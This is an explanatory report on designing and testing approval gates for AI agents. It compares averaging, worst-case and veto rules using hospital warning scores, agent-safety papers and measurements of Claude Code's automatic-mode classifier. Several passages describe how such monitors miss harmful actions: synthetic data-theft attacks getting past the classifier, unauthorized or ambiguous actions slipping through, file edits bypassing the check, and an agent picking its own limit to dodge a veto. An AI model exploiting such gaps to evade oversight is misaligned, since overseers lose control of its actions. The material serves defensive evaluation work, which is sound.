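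The veto caps the size of the risk that mild signals can dilute, but it doesn't end dilution altogether. With a privacy rating of 0.79, the email would average 0.35 and go out. T also has to be lower than the limits. An average can't exceed the highest signal, so if T were 0.8 too, any action whose average reached T would already have reached a limit, and the average would never change a decision.

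### Conditions before scores

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, describe a system that helps coordinate care for people with dementia who live at home. Fixed rules first remove every action that fails a yes-or-no check on consent, on the roles of the people involved, on approval, or on the quality of the data. A planner then ranks the remaining actions by

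benefit − λ₁ × harm − λ₂ × workload − λ₃ × uncertainty,

where each λ sets how much a drawback counts. Saving staff time can make one permitted action rank above another, but it can't make up for missing consent.

In one example, a pill dispenser has no record of a scheduled dose. The agent may send the patient a reminder, because the care plan allows it and a reminder does no lasting harm. The agent needs a named person's approval before asking a professional to review the case. It can't change the medication, because it has no tool to do so. If the patient has withdrawn consent for a relative to be a contact, the agent can't message that relative, even if the message would be useful.

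The same kind of check would apply to the email of payment records. If the firm requires a manager's signed approval before such records leave the company, and no manager has signed, the gate holds the email before calculating any score. The score could still rank the permitted alternatives, such as asking the manager for approval or preparing a copy without names.

Medda and Gong's software reached the required result in all 18 scripted situations they tested. Without the policy checks, it passed only 13, made five calls that broke the rules, and skipped all three required hand-offs to a person. Medda and Gong wrote the situations and proposed actions themselves and used simulated tools, so the test confirms that the checks work as designed but can't show that patients are safer.

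The system also permits each action only within a set range of "workflow risk", a weighted average of likelihood, harm, uncertainty and departure from routine. This hard condition is weaker than the others because it applies to an average, which can miss a severe risk. With equal weights, the highest possible harm and ratings of 0.1 on the other three give a workflow risk of only 0.33 (calculated from the published formula, with assumed weights).

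Surapani and colleagues want bans on certain disclosures to hold at any score. They also argue that someone must have authorized the specific action. A valid credential identifies the agent, but it doesn't show that a person delegated this task. A manager who gave the agent a mailbox for sending payment reminders hasn't agreed to let it send out the payment records.

Claude Code's automatic mode has a similar ban. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, including data theft, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. The agent can ask the user for permission after most other blocks, but for these actions the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own bans, which hold even when their users ask for the action. Under such a ban, the accounting agent couldn't send the payment records even with a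 manager's agreement, so a ban suits only actions that the firm would never want the agent to take.

However, a "never approve" rule applies only if a model recognizes that an action belongs in the banned category. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, including attempts at data theft. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary traffic, so the miss rate in normal use may differ.

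### Separate limits and a stricter average

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a protocol from the research lab of the bank Santander for deciding whether to automate a job role. A gate for single actions could use the same arithmetic. The protocol first requires a net benefit of at least 15%. It then rates the role from 0 to 1 on four risks: loss of unwritten know-how, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust.

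A rating of 0.70 or more on any of these risks rules out full automation. If the risk is to know-how or resilience, a person keeps doing the work. If it is regulatory, the AI does the work under human supervision. If it concerns trust, the AI assists and a person decides.

Even if a role passes every limit, a person must supervise the AI if the role's weighted average is 0.60 or higher. For example, a role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes each limit but needs supervision because its average is 0.65.

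The 0.60 threshold is meant to flag roles with two or more risks close to their limits, but whether it does depends on the remaining ratings. The weights are 0.30 for know-how, 0.25 for resilience, 0.30 for regulation and 0.15 for trust. A role that scores 0.69 on the first three and zero for trust has a weighted average of 0.59, so the protocol would automate it (calculated from the published weights). The lab chose the weights by internal consensus and set the threshold using four example roles.

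Averaging can also dilute a high rating before it is compared with a veto limit. Each of the four risks is a weighted sum of three narrower ratings, none with a weight above 0.4. In regulatory exposure, for example, the consequences of the role's decisions for customers have a weight of 0.4. A role with the highest possible rating for consequences would score only 0.4 on regulatory exposure if the other two ratings were zero, far below the limit of 0.70. A veto therefore works best when it is applied to the narrower ratings before they are combined.

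With these thresholds, an approval gate would stop the email of payment records, because its privacy rating is above 0.70. It would let the billing change run, since three ratings of 0.55 pass both tests. A team that considers the billing change dangerous would need a lower threshold for the average.

### A veto beside the sum

In *Epi-Logic*, Wetzk (2026) proposes a monitor that detects when an agent is working from assumptions that no longer hold. It combines seven graded warning signs in a weighted sum. Separate checks outside the sum look for outdated information, situations that the agent's current approach doesn't cover, and breaches of legal or safety boundaries. Wetzk argues that when a newer source has replaced the agent's information, the problem is just as serious even if all other readings are normal. If this check were part of the sum, normal readings on the seven warning signs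 could offset it.

A veto can have a milder effect than refusal. In one of Wetzk's scenarios, a doctor asks a clinical assistant whether a drug suits a patient with heart failure and depression. The assistant relies on a guideline that a newer edition has replaced, but its answer is fluent and consistent, so all seven warning signs look normal. The veto still puts the assistant in a warning mode, so it answers less confidently and says its information may be out of date. Of the two stricter modes, one requires human approval for important actions and the other suspends the agent.

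In a gate built this way, the email's average of 0.40 would not trigger a review, but a separate check would find that the address isn't on the firm's list of approved recipients and require a person's approval. The decision to run or review an action is the same whether the gate applies the veto before the sum or alongside it. Calculating the score even when the veto applies takes more work, but the reviewer sees both, and the firm can later check how often a veto stopped an action that the score would have allowed. *AURA* also has optional overrides that work beside a score, and it can store a standing requirement for human review in its memory.

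Wetzk also proposes a running total for moderate risks that persist:

new total = max(0, old total + score − normal level − tolerance).

If the normal level is 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.05, each score of 0.45 adds 0.10. After five such scores the total is 0.50, which could trigger a review even though no single score came near 0.6. The framework is a proposal, and Wetzk presents its claims as untested hypotheses.

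### Any one of three signals

Some gates have several triggers and no combined score. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a common pattern, with sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers. The gate that Pal and Bhattacharya designed for a company's purchasing process uses a worst-case rule with a separate limit for each signal. It escalates a step if the records contain too few examples of the same situation, the next step is too hard to predict, or the value rating is too high.

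This gate would probably escalate the accounting agent's email, because the agent has never written to that address and the records would contain few similar cases. But none of the gate's three signals measures privacy, so, like an anomaly detector, it could let the same email through once such emails had become routine.

Pal and Bhattacharya measure unpredictability in bits, where one bit corresponds to two equally likely next steps and two bits to four. They applied the gate to the records of 251,734 purchase items, requiring at least 50 past examples and a value rating of no more than 0.6. Raising the limit on unpredictability from 1.5 to 2.0 bits increased the share of steps that needed no review from 53.3% to 72.2%, and the share of purchases that needed no review at any step from 7.1% to 49.6%.

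The jump happened because a few situations are very common. In the most recent fifth of the records, set aside for testing, 33 situations had an unpredictability between the two limits. They accounted for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of purchases passed through at least one of them.

The researchers also ran a simulated agent on these later records. Raising the limit cut the number of human reviews per purchase from 3.02 to 2.26. But it also lowered the share of purchases in which every unreviewed step matched what had actually happened, from 55.6% to 49.6%. A step that differs from the record isn't necessarily harmful, so these percentages measure predictability more than safety.

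### A tree instead of a number

Security teams can rank software flaws without calculating a score. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a team answers a series of questions about a flaw, and the answers determine what action to take. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the team considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly it could affect the organization's work and the public. The outcomes range from "track" (repairing the flaw on the normal schedule) to "act" (repairing it as soon as possible).

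The first question in a similar tree for the accounting agent could be whether any law or policy forbids the action. If not, the next could be whether the action sends sensitive data outside the firm, and then whether anyone can undo it. The email sends sensitive data and nobody can recall it, so a person has to review it. This branch has no questions about financial or operational harm, so low ratings for those can't offset the privacy risk. Another branch could require review when three risks are all moderate, as they are for the billing change. However, a tree doesn't rank actions that reach the same outcome, so a reviewer with 40 requests waiting needs another way to decide which to read first.

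### The hospital score with an extra trigger

There is little evidence about real outcomes for any of these designs. Hospitals have used a similar hybrid, an early warning score, for years, and researchers have compared its alarms with what happened to patients. The Royal College of Physicians introduced the score in 2012 to help staff notice patients who are getting worse, according to its report *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

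A nurse gives up to three points for each of six signs: breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness. A patient on extra oxygen gets two more points. Under the original rules, the nurse called a doctor if the total was five or more, or if any one sign scored three.

A patient who is breathing 26 times a minute but is otherwise normal has a total score of only three, but staff call the doctor because all three points come from one sign. Another patient has a breathing rate of 22, a pulse of 115 and a temperature of 38.5°C, which score two, two and one. No sign is extreme, but the total of five is high enough for staff to call the doctor. The email is like the first patient, and the billing change is like the second.

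The group that designed the score added the single-sign trigger because it worried that staff might ignore an extreme reading when the total was low, though it expected this to be very unusual. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested whether the trigger was worth the extra work. They used 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, England, and checked whether each patient died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly needed intensive care within 24 hours. The table compares the odds of any of these outcomes with the odds at a total of five.

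| Total | One sign scores 3? | Doctor called under the original rules? | Odds relative to a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Either | Yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.54 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.41 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 3 | No | No | 0.20 |

Among patients with the same total, those with an extreme sign had slightly higher odds of a bad outcome, but chance could explain the difference. The total mattered more. Patients with one extreme sign and a total of three had only about a quarter of the odds of patients with a total of five, yet the original rules required a call to a doctor for both.

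Adding the single-sign trigger would have raised calls to doctors from 220 to 307 a day, a 40% increase. The number of patients with bad outcomes whom the score flagged beforehand would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, a 3% increase. Only 3.8% of readings depended on the extra trigger, but calls to doctors are rare too, so a trigger that seldom fires can still add a lot of work.

By these figures, the total alone led to about 74 calls for each patient it caught, while the extra trigger led to roughly 1,000 for each additional patient (calculated from the published daily averages). If an approval gate had the same rates and each review cost $50, the extra trigger would cost about $50,000 for each additional harmful action it caught. If reviewers never made mistakes, that would be worth paying to prevent a $1 million loss but not a $5,000 one.

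The benefit looks larger when measured in misses. The total alone missed 6.4% of the patients with bad outcomes, and the extra trigger reduced this to 3.7%, a cut of about two fifths. The study counted a patient as caught if an alarm came at any time in the last 24 hours, so it can't show whether the extra trigger gave doctors an earlier warning.

Jarvis and colleagues give another reason the data may understate the trigger's value. The Portsmouth hospitals didn't use the single-sign trigger, but staff could call for help whenever they were worried. Staff may have been quicker to notice and treat a patient with one extreme reading, which would make such readings look less dangerous. The data also come from a single hospital trust, and some of the researchers had helped develop the score on which NEWS was based.

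The Royal College of Physicians accepted the finding, and in 2017 it stopped treating one extreme sign as equal to a total score of five. Its *Chart 4* (2017) requires readings at least every hour after one extreme sign, and the patient's own medical team decides whether to call for more help. A total of five or more requires an urgent assessment. A gate could copy this by sending an action with one high rating to the person who gave the agent its task, and an action with a high combined score to a specialist.

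Guidance on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, treats an extreme sign differently. One extreme sign raises the patient's risk by one level, whereas a full veto would raise it to the highest level. According to Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for doctors, a total score of five or six normally means moderate risk, but it means high risk if one sign scores three. Such a sign also raises a total of three or four from low to moderate risk.

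### Later evidence on single signs

More recent evidence supports acting on single signs. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes a US federal hospital that doesn't add up points. Any one of 14 warning signs brings an intensive-care nurse and doctor to the bedside within ten minutes. Of 182 such calls over almost 14 months, only 5.5% involved patients who would have reached seven points on NEWS, that system's threshold for calling the emergency team. Yet 67% of the patients moved to a higher level of care.

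The researchers conclude that their system outperformed NEWS, but the study had no control group and included only patients for whom staff had called, so it can't show how many other patients NEWS would have caught. Of the signs that prompted the calls, 47.3% have no equivalent in NEWS, including a general "condition of concern". The wider range of signs and the fast response may explain the results as much as the rule for combining the signs does. The hospital also had only about three calls a week, so its staff had little reason to tire of them.

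By contrast, *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration*, guidance from the RCGP, Britain's college of family doctors, rates systems that rely on single "red flags" as worse than combined scores at both catching sick patients and avoiding false alarms.

The evidence that either approach saves lives is weak. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that reviews and randomized trials have found no clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores, although several studies show that NEWS predicts bad outcomes. An accurate alarm helps only if staff hadn't already noticed the problem and can act on it. An approval gate has one advantage over a hospital score because it can hold the agent's action until someone responds.

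### Cliffs at the limits

With any fixed limit, a tiny difference in score can change the decision. Suppose a checker's ratings have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the limit is 0.8. An action that deserves 0.78 will then reach the limit about one time in three. This error matters more when reaching the limit leads to refusal than when it leads to a quick look by a colleague, so a graded response like the one in the 2017 hospital rules makes errors near the limit less serious. The gradual version of ELECTRE's veto threshold makes the change less abrupt in the formula itself.

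The Santander protocol handles some borderline cases by setting an end date on the approval. It assumes, for example, that exposure to regulation rises by 0.05 a year. A role that scores 0.62 today would reach 0.77 in three years, so the protocol allows automation now but requires a new assessment by then. A firm could also set an end date when it gives an agent standing permission to write to a contractor.

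### Lists that keep growing

Vetoes are easy to add after an incident but hard to remove, because whoever removes one may be blamed for the next accident. Each new veto can only increase the number of escalations, and with enough vetoes the combined score has little effect on which actions need approval. Reviewers who see more requests may also read them less carefully, as Anthropic's study of testers suggests.

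The US hospital regularly revises its list of warning signs, partly according to how often each one triggers a call. Frequency alone is a poor guide, since a veto against rare disasters should seldom fire. A more useful measure is how often each veto catches something the score would have missed. In the Portsmouth data, a temperature of 35.0°C or below was the only extreme sign that carried a significantly higher risk than a total score of five, and only for cardiac arrest.

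Jarvis and colleagues suggest setting more extreme limits for single vital signs, perhaps at the point where a patient's risk matches that of a total score of five. An approval gate could set each veto the same way, at the rating where actions have turned out to be as harmful as those that just reach the combined threshold. This requires records of what happened after similar actions, which a new gate won't have.

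A long list can also leave an agent with no permitted action. In that case, Medda and Gong's system refuses the action, asks for clarification or passes the case to a named person. It also has emergency procedures that the care service approves in advance and the planner can't downgrade. Without such an exception, a rule meant to protect a patient's privacy could delay a call for help.

### Vetoes based on unreliable signals

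Averaging lets accurate signals partly correct a mistaken one. A veto removes that protection, so it suits facts that software can verify, such as whether a manager has signed an approval. A model's privacy rating of 0.95 is better used to request a review than to refuse the action. Wetzk makes a similar distinction for outdated information. Proof that a newer document has replaced the old one triggers the veto, while age alone only leads to closer checking.

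Even a factual check depends on current records. When Medda and Gong removed the part of the system that stores consent and roles but left the policy checks running, the agent made simulated calls that contacted someone whose consent had been withdrawn and disclosed information to the wrong recipient. A firm's list of approved recipients has the same problem if nobody removes a contractor whose work has ended.

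A limit that suits most cases can also be wrong for a particular group. On the original hospital chart, an oxygen level of 91% or below scored three points. But for some patients with chronic lung disease, doctors aim for a level between 88% and 92%, so the score could raise an alarm when treatment was going as planned. The Royal College of Physicians heard that these alarms could encourage staff to give such patients more oxygen, which can cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide. The College's 2017 version of the chart has a separate oxygen scale for patients known to have the condition.

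A payroll agent that routinely handles personal data may also need a different privacy limit from the accounting agent's. A person should set that limit in advance, because otherwise the agent could choose a limit that lets it avoid the veto.

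## How can a team test which rule suits its agent?

A firm can choose the payroll agent's rule and limit by testing several candidates before any of them controls a live agent. Some tests need no records of past actions, because the team can enter made-up signals and look at the decisions.

### Checks that need no data

A team can start by setting each signal to its maximum in turn, with the others at zero, and checking whether the rule stops the action. If the firm wants a severe privacy risk to stop an action by itself, the privacy signal has to pass this test. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, cites a software vendor's introductory example that fails it. The example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6, but the largest weight is 0.45, so a message that is certain to be asking for a password scores only 0.45 if the other two probabilities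 are zero. All five factors in the Skill Agentic Risk Score also fail the test.

The team should add a signal that is always zero and check that no decision changes. Under an average, decisions can change because the extra zero lowers the score. The team should also switch a checker off and see how the gate's decisions change. Zabolotnii proposes a rule that counts a required check as failed if it returns no result, so a crashed privacy checker isn't treated as a harmless reading.

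Raising a signal should never make the decision more lenient. Plain averages, sums and maximums pass this check, but a rule with exceptions may not. Suppose a gate averages only the signals that apply, and sends an action to a person for review if the average is at least 0.6. An action with 0.95 for privacy and 0.30 for financial harm averages 0.63, so a person reviews it. If the agent adds a step with an operational risk of 0.10, a third signal applies, the average drops to 0.45, and the action runs without review. If a language model gives the verdict, the team has no formula to inspect and has to test pairs of actions that differ in risk, such as the same email with ten customer records and with 10,000.

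Finally, the team can vary the weights and limits. Hossain and colleagues did this for two skill profiles, whose scores hardly changed under equal weights. But five factors with four levels each allow only 1,024 combinations, so a computer can try them all. Equal weights change the band of 76 combinations, moving 11 from malicious to suspicious and 65 from benign to suspicious (calculated from the published formula and bands). Each of those 65 has a total of six points, at least three of which come from sensitive data and irreversible actions together. How much this matters depends on how often real skills have such ratings. The choice of model to supply the ratings may matter more, since detection rates ranged from 35% to 95% across four models.

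Changing the kind of average can change decisions even when the ranking stays the same. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting language models on moral questions, combined its scores with four kinds of average. The top three methods stayed the same, but one method's score rose from 0.224 to 0.392, which would cross a threshold of 0.3.

The weights in a weighted average can change the decision only when some signals are above the threshold and others are below it. In the Santander protocol, for example, a role with all four ratings below 0.60 can't reach the average's threshold of 0.60 under any weights. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the average's decisions are sensitive to the weights, and a team testing that sensitivity can concentrate on cases with ratings on both sides of the threshold.

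### Building a labeled set of actions

To compare rules that pass these checks, the team needs a set of actions and a label for each one that says whether a person should have reviewed it. The rules have different weaknesses, so the set needs several groups:

- actions with one severe risk, such as the email of payment records
- actions with several moderate risks, such as the change to the billing system
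- harmless actions for which one checker gives a mistaken high rating
- ordinary harmless actions

The people who built the gate shouldn't write all the test cases, because they tend to think of problems it already catches. Zabolotnii wrote 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file, half of them harmful. After he improved the detectors, a rule that refuses an action if any detector fires blocked all 87 harmful changes. He then had another company's language model write 124 new cases from the written policy alone. The same rule let through 35 of the 79 harmful ones. Some of those were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, or were faults in the test setup. Without them, the rule missed 16 of 62.

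Near-copies in the test set can also mislead a team, because twenty versions of one case add little information but make the result look much more certain. An earlier version of Zabolotnii's study reported 280 cases, but most were small variations on a few templates.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin", which is a useful design for the harmless cases. In each dangerous task, a coding agent runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The twin has the same request and command but a harmless tool. A language model that read only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the safe twins at least once. When the researchers first ran each command in a sandbox and showed the model what had changed, it blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the twins. If a gate's signals are identical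 for an action and its safe twin, no aggregation rule can separate them, and the team needs a better checker.

### Comparing rules at the same escalation rate

An action's highest risk signal is never below the average of its signals, so at the same threshold a worst-case rule escalates every action that an averaging rule does, and usually more. It will catch at least as many harmful actions, but perhaps only because it is stricter.

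For this reason, Zabolotnii nearly concluded, wrongly, that the weighted sum was worse than the any-detector rule. With the vendor's weights and threshold of 0.6, the weighted sum let through 56 of the 63 changes that the gate should have blocked outright, while the any-detector rule let through none. But when he tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, 30 matched the any-detector rule on every case, including its two false alarms.

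A fairer method is to decide how many actions reviewers can handle and set each rule's threshold to escalate that many. Constellation Network, which makes a detector for planted instructions, does something similar when it compares itself with competitors, resetting its threshold to match each competitor's published false-alarm rate. An exact match may be impossible when ratings are coarse. If 180 actions out of 1,000 share the top rating of "high", a worst-case rule can't escalate exactly 100, so the team should set the other rules to escalate 180 too.

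The table shows an invented test in which each rule escalates 100 of 1,000 actions. The first four rows give the number escalated from each group.

| Invented example | Actions | Loss per miss | Average | Worst case | Veto plus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One severe risk | 20 | $200,000 | 6 | 18 | 17 |
| Several moderate risks | 40 | $20,000 | 34 | 10 | 27 |
| Harmless, one noisy signal | 140 | $0 | 10 | 62 | 41 |
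| Other harmless actions | 800 | $0 | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| Total escalated | | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful actions missed | | | 20 | 32 | 16 |
| Loss from misses | | | $2,920,000 | $1,000,000 | $860,000 |

The average misses fewer harmful actions than the worst-case rule, but the ones it misses do almost three times as much damage. With these counts, the worst-case rule has the lower loss whenever a severe miss does more than twice as much damage as a moderate one. The combined rule beats the worst-case rule only if a severe miss does less than 17 times as much damage as a moderate one. Neither result would be visible in a single accuracy figure, so the team should report each group separately.

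The combined rule has an unfair advantage if the team picks its settings on the same actions it uses to measure the result. Many pairs of veto limit and average threshold escalate 100 actions, and the pair that performs best may do so partly by chance. The team can avoid this by choosing the settings on half of the actions and measuring the result on the other half.

Test sets also contain far more harm than ordinary work does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that catches 63.2% of failed agent runs and wrongly flags 10% of successful ones. In its test data, where 87% of runs failed, almost 98% of its alarms were correct. The expected share of correct alarms is

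caught × f ÷ (caught × f + wrongly flagged × (1 − f)),

where f is the share of runs that fail. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of the alarms are correct, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. The team should therefore set its thresholds on a sample of ordinary traffic, where it can see how many requests reviewers would receive, and then apply them to the labeled set.

### Published comparisons

No published study appears to compare averages, worst-case rules and combinations of the two on graded risk signals from real agent actions with known outcomes. Zabolotnii's test is the closest, but it uses invented cases and detectors that return only yes or no. He proves that for such signals, a weighted sum and a rule triggered by any single detector agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided each detector fires alone in some case. At that setting, one signal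 cannot offset another. The proof doesn't cover noisy scores between 0 and 1, for which the choice of rule is harder.

Other studies combine scores across the steps of an agent's run instead of across kinds of harm. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* scores each step by how unusual the agent's internal state is, then compares four ways to score the whole run. It compares them by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC needs no threshold, so it avoids the problem of strictness.

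The highest step score was best or tied for best on only three of 13 datasets. It did well when a single step revealed the failure. In one set of 150 simulated customer-service runs, for example, it reached 0.81, while the average reached 0.65. On arithmetic problems, a mistake tended to affect several steps mildly, and in one such set the average of the three highest scores reached 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the single highest. The first case resembles one severe risk, and the second resembles several moderate ones. The researchers had chosen the highest score in advance and kept it for their main results, because switching afterward to whichever rule looked best would have biased the test.

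The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), an agent's average confidence across its steps predicted success on telecom support tasks with an AUROC of 0.725. Combining the same step scores another way gave 0.228, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Averaging did best in a study where several models estimated the same thing. *DataShield* (2026) uses a group of language models to find risky examples in training data. It compared the minimum, maximum and mean of the models' scores while keeping the amount of data removed fixed. The mean led to the lowest harm in all 16 comparisons shown. This fits the earlier distinction between several estimates of one hazard and separate harms, but it provides little evidence on how to combine privacy risks with financial ones.

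Stability alone is a poor test of a rule. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained safety classifiers to give consistent scores to paraphrases of the same text. Training toward the mean score often produced the fewest changes of verdict, but it did so by pushing scores toward "safe", and accuracy fell.

### Eighteen models under two rules

A public dashboard from September 2026 shows how much the choice of rule can change a published result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* scores AI models on four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The researchers reword each item in several ways and place it in a simulated workplace. Higher scores mean safer answers. Users can switch between the average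 over these versions and a worst case based on each item's lowest score.

All 18 models score lower in the worst case than on average, by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, at 72.4 and 72.3, but in the worst case Llama falls to 35.8 and Gemma only to 50.3. Llama's safe answers evidently depend more on how someone words the request, which can't be seen from the averages alone.

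The drop itself isn't evidence that the worst case is more accurate, because a minimum can't be higher than an average, and random variation lowers it further. Some rewordings may also have changed the question, which can affect a minimum more than an average. A person who compared 96 of them with the originals judged that 83% tested the same harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. The dashboard shows that the choice of rule matters, but it can't show which rule is right because it has no record of real harm to compare either score with.

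The researchers also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Seventeen said they could tell which of the two methods it was showing, but only ten said they understood what the scores don't represent.

### A stress test of Claude Code

AmPermBench tests a gate on an agent's actions, not on a model's answers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for Claude Code's automatic mode. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves some doubt about how far the agent may go. The tasks were to clean up code branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete old build files, according to *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing. The researchers varied how specific the request was, how much the action could affect, and how risky the setting was.

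The agent took 253 actions that changed something. A language model labeled the actions, and people checked its labels. The gate let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized, compared with the 17% Anthropic reported for real traffic. Ji and colleagues don't regard the two figures as contradictory, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the test in early 2026.

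Automatic mode has no scoring formula, so the benchmark can't be used to compare aggregation rules. But it shows why a test should follow the agent's actions from start to finish. 93 of the 253 actions, all file edits inside the project folder, bypassed the classifier. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses (calculated from the published rates). A test of the classifier alone would have left out those 51 misses, and a better aggregation rule would not have prevented them.

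By changing one property at a time, a team can also see patterns that don't show up in an overall rate. The miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% when actions could affect more objects, so the gate became stricter as the stakes rose. Needless blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8% in the riskier settings.

### How many harmful cases are enough?

Suppose a gate stops all 30 severe actions in a test. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect result, so the test can't rule out a miss rate much below that. In general, if a gate stops all n independent harmful actions, the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is about

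3 ÷ n.

Thirty cases leave room for a miss rate of about 10%, and it takes 300 to bring this down to 1%.

Repeated tests of the same case provide less evidence than tests of different cases. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded in automatic mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. But an outside company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

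When a gate misses some actions, the plausible range for its true miss rate is wider than many people expect. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Even with the 142 unauthorized actions in AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues had a range of 73.8% to 87.4%. A team needs roughly 140 harmful cases to estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within five percentage points, and almost 900 to estimate it to within two. It needs that many for each group it wants to report separately.

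The invented table has only 20 severe actions. The worst-case rule missed two of them, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. The combined rule's $140,000 advantage is therefore not reliable, since one more severe miss would have eliminated it. But the averaging rule missed 14 severe actions, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A team needs fewer cases to compare two rules on the same actions than to estimate either rule's miss rate precisely, because only the actions on which the rules disagree affect the comparison. If the rules were equally good at catching severe actions, and they disagreed on six, there would be about a 3% chance that the same rule caught all six. But if the rules disagree on only one severe action in 20, the team would need about 120 severe actions to find six disagreements.

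Ordinary traffic will rarely contain enough severely harmful actions for this test. If one action in 10,000 is severely harmful, a team would have to label a million actions to find about 100 such cases. The team will therefore have to write most of its test cases or adapt them from past incidents, and estimate separately how often each kind of case occurs. It can use these cases to compare how much harm of a given kind each rule catches, but not to estimate how much harm the agent will cause.

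Live records also leave out the gate's misses, because reviewers see only the actions it escalates. Finding those misses requires someone to check actions that the gate allowed. Suppose a gate allows 9,900 actions in a week and a person examines 300 of them at random without finding any harm. The true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%, or almost 100 that week. The team will find useful cases faster if it examines more of the actions on which the candidate rules disagree, but it then has to account for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.
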